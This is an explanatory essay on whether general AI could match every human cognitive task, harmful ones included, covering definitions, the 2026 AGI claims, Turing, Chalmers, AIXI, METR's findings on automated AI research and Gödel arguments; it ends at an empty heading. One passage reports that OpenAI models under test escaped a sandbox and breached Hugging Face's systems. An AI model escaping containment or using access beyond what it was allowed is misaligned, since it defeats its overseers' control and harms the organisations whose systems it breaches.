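# Whether artificial systems can generalise to every human cognitive task, including harmful ones

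## The claim and the steps it contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in perceiving, reasoning, deciding or communicating rather than in physical work. Reading a scan, drafting a contract and planning a military campaign are cognitive tasks, but lifting a patient onto a stretcher is not. The boundary is rough, since a surgeon does both kinds of work, but it excludes most of robotics.

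Some cognitive tasks are harmful, such as defrauding a pensioner, breaking into a hospital's network or working out how to make a poison. Many accounts of catastrophic AI risk infer that a machine with general intelligence could do these tasks, because it could do every mental task a person can do. The inference is valid, but it depends mostly on the words "every" and "could", and it combines several claims that need quite different evidence.

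### Five steps

Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. Everything a human mind does, some machine could do.
2. People can build or train such a machine at a feasible cost.
3. One system, or one method of making systems, would cover all the tasks.
4. The harmful tasks are among them.
5. People who intend harm could use the ability.

The first step concerns what is possible, which is a question for philosophy and the theory of computation. Tests of existing products cannot refute it, because some other machine might succeed where today's machines fail. Cost is a separate question. A computer that simulated a brain neuron by neuron might do everything the brain does and still cost more than any government could afford.

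Generality is easy to overlook. A thousand specialist programs, each matching people at one task, would together do a great deal of human mental work without any of them being general. The difference matters for safety because somebody has to set out to build a harmful specialist, whereas a general system may gain the harmful ability along with the useful ones, and somebody then has to remove or block it. Whether even people have general intelligence is disputed, most publicly between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis.

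If a system can generalise to every human cognitive task, that seems trivially to include the harmful ones. But nearly every working definition of AGI requires only "most" or "virtually all" tasks, so the exceptions could include harmful tasks, and developers try to ensure that they do.

A system's abilities help a criminal only if the criminal can access them. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A system's misuse potential, meaning how much harm ill-intentioned people could do with its help, therefore depends on access and safeguards, and on what else the harmful project needs, such as money or laboratory equipment.

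### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from large language models. Developers make one by training a very large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in many passages of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly so that the right words become more likely. Later training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Abilities such as translation and debugging emerge from this training, without anyone programming in the rules.

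Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks next-word prediction is a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports Agüera y Arcas's suggestion that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Humans are a poor model for this, because people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models. If he is right, this supports the idea that one method can produce many abilities, including some its developers never aimed at, but it does not show that the method can produce every ability.

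A language model alone only returns text. An agent is, roughly, a model that software has connected to tools and set running in a loop, in which it issues a command, receives the result and picks the next command until it reaches some goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. The difference between a chatbot and an agent can matter a lot for harm. A chatbot can explain how intruders get into a computer network, but getting in takes a long series of actions, each depending on the result of the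 last.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The score records how often a system succeeded on those tasks under particular conditions. These conditions include the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. Changing the harness can change the score greatly. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Anyone who draws conclusions from a score about tasks outside the benchmark has to defend that further inference.

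Benchmarks mostly measure capability, which is what a system can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could act either way. The two can easily differ, since a system may be able to write a blackmail letter but almost never do so. In July 2026, it was disclosed that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The episode was evidence about both the models' capability to do this and their propensity to do it in that setting.

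Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with AI help than with the other resources available, such as search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to champion AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself but does it faster, so his uplift is in speed. A beginner attempting the same work might gain a new ability, so a figure for uplift means little without knowing who the user was.

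### What "general" could mean

Information Age quotes the definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that this definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, law and what a society chooses to reward. The definition also fits the question of harm badly, because harmful tasks such as poisoning a reservoir are not economically valuable work. A system could in principle meet the charter's standard and still be useless for such a task.

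Another widely cited definition requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This standard is based on a single person and is rather high for breadth, but it does not require the system to equal the best virologist or the best burglar.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person does. If a system can learn any skill that quickly, leaving a dangerous skill out of its training protects people only for as long as the system would need to learn it.

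*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, separates breadth (how wide a range of tasks a system covers) from performance (how well it does them), and grades performance against people. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" mean the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. On this scale, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate yet general, to use Musser's contrast.

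Rating skill and breadth separately makes it possible to ask how much of each a given harm requires. Some harms don't require a machine that can do everything. Sending a flood of fraudulent emails might need only moderate skill, applied many times at little cost. Designing a new pathogen would need expert skill in a few fields but hardly any breadth.

### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that the previous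 model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang did have one, since Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). His incentive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it has no bearing on what the model can do.

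A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, looked for a test in the two statements. Neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, according to its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted empirical test. The Next Web disagrees in part, reporting that Brockman was using another of OpenAI's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". That definition is still far from a test. Johnson asked Information Age which humans it refers to and what the systems are smarter at.

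In September Huang did not mention the definition of AGI he had accepted six months earlier. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March, he agreed with the host's proposal that AGI would be an AI able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. He said that this had already happened, and added that the company did not have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers accept this definition, which is much narrower than the usual ones.

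Marcus also had a test, and a far more careful one. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two men agree in it that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The terms of the bet settle points that the September statements left open.

One question is whom the machine must match. An ordinary adult can do four of the tasks, such as following a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two require an expert, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. The other four, which include making Nobel-calibre discoveries, require the ability of the most accomplished people alive. Forrester, a consultancy, complained that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. Under Forrester's own 2025 criteria, Astra already qualifies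 as AGI, though a "barely competent" one. The two sides are largely comparing the same machine with different people.

The bet also rules out using ten completely separate systems, but allows some tailoring to each task. Astra's launch shows why such a rule is needed. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society rightly concluded that Astra cannot necessarily do by itself what several systems have done together.

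Marcus and Brundage replace "in principle" with a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They ask whether a task is feasible, whether or not anybody has had a commercial reason to attempt it. In ordinary life, too, people may not use a system for a task it can do. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, had moved his old playlists to a new music service, but that he had to supervise it for three hours. This counts as a success by the standard of ability, though few people would pay for it.

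Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. One such failure would refute a claim about every cognitive task, but would barely weaken a claim about most economically valuable work.

None of the ten tasks in the bet is harmful, although writing bug-free code and making scientific discoveries can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. A system could pass all ten without showing whether it can help a poisoner, and one that failed most of them could still be dangerous. At the launch that set off the argument, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating, which does not depend on whether Astra is AGI, means that the model may be able to find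 and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

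## The case that a general machine would reach every human ability

Most of the arguments for expecting machines to match every human ability are older than Astra, and they do not depend on it. The four main arguments concern computation, the brain, learning and, most recently, AI systems that do AI research. They support different steps of the claim. People who conflate them tend to treat conclusions that only the newest argument could support as if they were as certain as the oldest argument.

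### One machine for every computation

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such device can do the work of any other if the other device's table is written on its tape. Turing applied this result to the mind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

Alan Turing started from a clerk who does sums by hand from a book of rules, with as much paper as the job needs. A digital computer has a store in place of the paper, an executive unit that does each small operation, and a control that keeps the operations in the right order. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states, and a table gives the next state for each present state and input. A clerk could look up entries in such a table, so one digital computer can imitate any machine of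 this kind, given the right program, enough storage and enough speed. A new mental task therefore needs no new hardware, and whether a machine could do it depends on whether a suitable program exists.

How much this covers depends on the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. According to the thesis, if a person with unlimited paper and time can work out an answer by following a definite procedure, without any insight, then Turing's device can too. Nobody can prove this, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea, but the many attempts to make it precise have all led to the same set of solvable problems. The thesis is about people following definite procedures, so it covers someone who composes a tune or senses that a witness is lying only if what happens in that person's brain is also a computation.

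In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a universal computing machine can simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so if Deutsch is right, some program behaves as the brain does. His proposal is a hypothesis about physics, and discovering a physical process that no computer could simulate would refute it.

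Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He liked the game because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, much as the term "cognitive task" does, and because typed questions can cover almost any subject. He devoted most of his paper to answering people who were sure a machine would fail.

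Many sceptics granted that machines could do a good deal, but named something they said no machine would ever do. Turing's list of examples includes being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He wrote that people seldom supported these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for a single purpose. English children may conclude in the same way that everybody speaks English. He attributed the machines' lack of variety to their small storage, since even a thousand digits had been rare until shortly before he wrote.

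Turing replied to some of the claims individually. One was that a machine would give itself away by never making mistakes in arithmetic, and he answered that its programmer could have it make some deliberately. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Turing observed that the Engine was a universal machine, so if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed and the right program. Others objected that nerves vary continuously whereas digital computers jump between states. Turing conceded that a digital computer could not predict exactly what a continuous machine would answer, but held that it could give the right sort of answer with the right frequencies, and that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. He also replied to an objection based on Gödel's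 theorem about the limits of formal proof.

These replies show that the critics had not proved their case, but they do not prove that machines could do what the critics said they couldn't. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments.

The main gap is between what a machine can compute in principle and what anyone could get it to compute with a practical amount of time and storage. Turing qualified his universality result with the phrase "considerations of speed apart", but storage matters just as much. He calculated that 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, can hold 10^150,000 different combinations. A program that listed the right response to each combination would be computable, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, far too few to store it.

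Developers now train their systems on examples instead of writing out the rules, which adds a further difficulty, because a task can be easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anybody to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. He meant to show how hard it is to rule out hidden laws of behaviour, but the program also illustrates the difficulty of learning from examples. Modern cryptography relies on tasks like this. Human abilities are presumably easier to learn, since people learn them, but that is a fact about people and does not follow from the theory of computation. Turing's argument, with the physical thesis added, supports only the first of the five steps, that some machine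 could do whatever a mind does.

### The brain as an existing example

A brain does all the human cognitive tasks in about a litre and a half of tissue, which suggests that the cost need not be astronomical. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this thought into explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" for within centuries. His emulation argument has three premises:

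1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from using the ability. IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, published a commentary complaining that Chalmers would not define "AI" when he gave the argument as a talk. He does define it in the paper. His definition treats intelligence as a single quantity comparable between systems, but he drops that assumption later in the paper.

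The best supported premise is that the brain is a machine, because every other organ seems to be one. A critic who denies this has to hold that something nonphysical affects neurons and that nobody could copy its effects. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical but sees little evidence for this stronger claim, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

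The philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have each argued that human thought can do things that conventional computation cannot. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. If the brain uses some non-algorithmic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses the same process. This reply works, but it doesn't cover conventional computers. If Penrose is right, an artificial mind may still be possible, but no program that runs on an ordinary chip, including any language model, could match human thought.

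The premise that people will be *able* to emulate the brain is much weaker. Chalmers supports it with the general progress of science and with the idea that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes to any degree of accuracy, which some philosophers deny. Neither is much evidence about how difficult emulation would be in practice. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons. The diagram did not record how strongly each connection acts, and it was not enough on its own to reproduce the worm's behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Chalmers thought that most neuroscientists found the popular dates for brain emulation too optimistic.

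The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block dispute the remaining premise, arguing that a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he also avoids their objection by counting only behaviour as intelligence. This is the right choice for questions about harm, because malicious code that works does the same damage whether or not its author understood it.

Emulation would cover every ability that any human has, with no separate argument needed for the harmful ones. An emulated average person could do only what that person can do, which probably excludes virology, but the same method would work on a virologist, a safe-breaker or a confidence trickster. However, no leading developer is building AI this way, and what holds for a copy of a trickster's brain may not hold for a network that a company has trained on text and then taught to refuse.

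Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. Turing had also compared building an intelligent machine to evolution. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace would need fifty years to write a program that could play his game, and proposed building a "child machine" and educating it instead. The experimenter would take the place of natural selection but, unlike natural selection, could trace a weakness to its cause and choose the change most likely to fix it.

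Evolution might have needed an enormously improbable run of events to produce human intelligence, and Chalmers lists this among the ways to resist the argument. The fact that evolution succeeded here is weaker evidence against this possibility than it seems, because nobody is around to notice on planets where it failed. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet's worth of organisms to search through. The argument assumes that human ingenuity can skip enough of that search, but how much it can skip is an open question.

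Still, both arguments make it hard to argue that human-level intelligence is impossible to build, and they partly support the second step, that people can build it at a feasible cost. In 2010 Chalmers gave human-level AI a better than even chance before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

### A measure of general learning

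Turing's child machine raises the question of whether one learner could acquire every ability, or whether each ability needs a learner of its own. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the question a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

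Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π (pi) is the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action given everything the agent has seen so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment μ (mu), such as a maze, a card game or a stock market, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some agreed computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in that program. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

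Suppose there are only two environments. Environment A rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, and its shortest program is 2 bits long. Environment B rewards the agent for following a more complicated pattern, and its shortest program is 5 bits long. A specialist is perfect in A and useless in B, while a generalist does fairly well in both.

| Agent | Reward in A (weight 1/4) | Reward in B (weight 1/32) | Score |
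|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.225 |

The specialist wins, although most people would call the generalist more general. Across the full, infinite set of environments, however, an agent cannot do well by mastering just one. The weighting is needed because, if every possible environment counted equally, success in some would cancel out failure in others, which is roughly what the no-free-lunch theorems state. Favouring simple environments assumes that the world has regularities with descriptions short enough to discover.

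Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that achieves the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI applies this one rule to every task, with no separate module for language, chess or chemistry. This is the most rigorous support available for the third step, that a single method could cover all the tasks.

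However, no computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the shorter candidates to see which reproduce it. Some would run forever without producing the output, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is merely slow. Hutter also designed a computable version, which is limited to programs up to a certain length and running time, but the computation it needs doubles with each extra bit of permitted length. With a limit of 300 bits (about 38 characters of text), it must check some 10^90 programs before every action.

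People are not ideal agents either, so a machine could match them without being AIXI. But the mathematical guarantee applies to AIXI, which nobody can build. The measure gives an environment that takes 300 bits to describe a weight of less than one in 10^90, and nursing, litigation and fraud would take vastly more than 300 bits. A buildable agent could fail at a million such tasks and still score almost exactly what it would have scored by succeeding, so a near-perfect score does not imply that the agent can do any job that a person does.

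### Language as a route to generality

A less demanding version of the same idea relies on language models. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their reasoning depends on what it takes to predict text well.

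A training passage might contain the multiplication problem 417 × 386, followed by the answer. A network could memorise that answer, but there are too many possible problems to memorise them all, so a network that has learned to multiply will make fewer errors across the training data. The same applies to a case history that ends with a diagnosis, the record of a chess game, or a bug report followed by the repair. Training adjusts the network to reduce errors of every sort, so it favours any ability that helps. According to Agüera y Arcas, the resulting model can be asked to do an open-ended range of tasks. Where the model is weak, it can use language to call on other software that has the abilities it lacks.

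Unlike AIXI, this method exists and works on a great many tasks, so it is much stronger evidence for the third step than a theorem about an impossible machine. It also bears on the fourth step. Prediction favours skill at describing an intrusion into a computer network for the same reason that it favours skill at describing a repair, unless the developers remove passages about intrusions.

However, training does not necessarily produce every ability it favours. An ability helps a model predict text only to the extent that the text reflects it, and some human skills barely appear in writing. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse without being able to write down the signs. Criminals who were never caught had good reason not to publish their methods. Later training that rewards good answers can go beyond what people have written, but a person or program has to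 judge those answers.

Joscha Bach, another early champion of AGI, raises a different objection in Musser's article. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet, and would learn better than people while reading less. If he is right that current models are poor learners, their wide range of abilities may come largely from the range of what people have written. They would then do well on familiar tasks and struggle with tasks that people have written little about. That may not matter for most practical purposes, but the claim covers *every* cognitive task, so it would fail on these.

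### Machines that do AI research

AI systems that can do AI research may be able to close all these gaps. They could find whatever method, data or design the remaining human tasks require, and build systems that can do them. On this argument, a machine would not need every ability at the start, because its ability to do AI research would eventually produce the rest.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He assumed a machine that could already do everything, but his argument requires only that it can design machines.

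Chalmers posits an ability, G, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. He also posits a second ability, H, that people care about for its own sake and that always rises when G increases enough. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will grow with each generation of systems, and H will grow with it.

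The outcome then depends on whether the gains hold up. If each generation is 10% better than the one that designed it, the 49th is more than a hundred times as good as the starting point. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21%. Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion of this kind, but he guessed that the gains would, if anything, increase. He thought the most likely obstacle overall was that people or the machines themselves would choose to stop.

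In 2010 nobody could test these claims. By 2026 AI systems were writing much of the code at the companies that make them, and outsiders could at least try to measure the result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

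METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that AECI scores had lately been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

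For Good's argument, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in the computation used for training did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

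Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of what it shows.

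If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats progress as coming from training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress, and the total rises from two units to four while compute still contributes one, then algorithmic progress must triple. Cotra's own assumptions give an algorithmic speed-up of about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

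Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally in a standard economic model of production, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times the labour. Because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, Cotra raises the labour now required to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally reported that their productivity had risen about twelvefold. The similarity between these figures is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because people often misjudge their own productivity and the model's assumptions are loose.

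Thomas Kwa, also of METR, reached a lower figure from different data, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic's staff were producing about eight times as much code as before. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, the same kind of model gives a research speed-up of √8, or about 2.8, from coding alone. Kwa also considered whether the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. If it were, researchers who used their time well could at most have doubled their code output, so the eightfold rise is evidence against a strict bottleneck. One reply to his post was that when code is easier to produce, people can test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

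The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more damaging objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reward to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that jump to AI coding assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could simply reflect the same improvement in training, made later. Epoch AI likewise found that three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. This reading would also help explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since OpenAI's earlier jump would already be part of the baseline.

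A better training method raises the speed of progress to a new, roughly constant level, whereas Good's loop should keep raising it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step up followed by steady progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Good described. The public evidence leaves the cause open, though METR's hidden evidence may well settle it.

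Anthropic's threshold for this situation was progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

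In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling with no matching jump in compute refutes economists who thought a shortage of compute would cancel out almost any gain in labour, but compute could still become the limit somewhat later. Davidson considers an explosion far from inevitable, but expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

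Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week after METR's report, Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

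The weakest part of the automated-research argument is Patel's step from AI research to "every field". Chalmers called this problem a correlation obstacle, meaning that a self-improving ability might not improve other abilities, such as science, making weapons or being happy. He suggested that a system good at design need not have the other abilities itself, so long as it can create systems that do.

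Automated researchers trying to create such a system would still need a way to tell whether it works. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence in METR's assessment concerns tasks with clear answers, where a research system can run thousands of trials a day and keep whatever scores best. But a fraud that depends on winning someone's trust over six months gives one result after six months, and an experiment with a living virus takes as long as the virus takes to grow. Automated researchers could avoid these delays by building good simulations, or by finding methods that learn from far fewer trials, as people do. Both are possible, but how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks is weak evidence that either will happen soon.

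## The case that some human abilities are out of reach

Some critics think that machines will never match certain human abilities. John Lucas and Roger Penrose base their case against conventional computers on a theorem about mathematical proof. If they are right, the first of the five steps is false for such machines. More recent critics mostly accept that a computer could imitate a brain in principle, but they dispute the second step because they think nobody could find the right program.

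### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms, with rules for deriving further statements that are exact enough for a computer to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that consistent formal systems containing basic arithmetic are incomplete, meaning that there are arithmetical statements they can neither prove nor refute.

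Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about what a system proves. For any such system S, he could then write an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that a proof of G exists, which is the negation of G. S would then be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

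Lucas (1961) and Penrose (1989, 1994) used this result to argue that minds are not computers. Suppose a computer could produce exactly the mathematical truths that some mathematician could establish. Its output would be the theorems of a formal system S. The mathematician can study S, follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but the computer cannot prove G, so it does not match the mathematician. Adding G as an axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable statement. The same reasoning applies to any program. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still counts this argument among the serious challenges to the computational theory of mind.

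Critics reply that the mathematician may not be able to see that G is true. Gödel proved that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional too. To go further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. But S is supposed to contain everything the mathematician can establish, so the mathematician would have to know that their own reasoning will never produce a contradiction, which nobody is in a position to know. Charlesworth (2019) points out in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* that Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their own research.

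Penrose thinks such slips don't matter, because mathematicians can find and correct them, and what counts is what they would accept after careful checking. This is a fair description of mathematics, but a program can also check and correct its work, and the mathematician still has no proof that the corrected beliefs are free of contradiction. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person who was equivalent to some machine might be unable to find out which one. A program that matched a mathematician could be so large that nobody could work out what its statement G was, let alone judge it.

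Charlesworth thinks Gödel's theorem does not apply to human reasoning. In the formal systems the theorem covers, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove every statement, including 0 = 1. People who hold contradictory beliefs do not end up believing everything. Psychological experiments also suggest that people reason largely by imagining situations rather than by applying rules of inference.

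Gödel himself argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a particular true statement of arithmetic that the mind can never master. If the second is true, people have the same kind of limit as machines. Charlesworth objects that even this either/or claim assumes that people reason infallibly and only by formal rules.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI systems. They consider a system that may decline to answer but never makes a false claim, and whose accuracy people take for granted. They prove that people can solve some problems that such a system cannot. This limit does not apply to systems that sometimes make mistakes, as people and all current AI systems do.

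Even a sound version of the Gödel argument would have little bearing on harmful tasks. It would show that machines cannot do *every* human cognitive task, but the exception would be proving a mathematical statement that no fraudster or hacker needs to prove. Penrose also believes that machines lack understanding in general, which would matter far more if true, but the Gödel argument is his main reason for believing it.

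### Skill that nobody can write down

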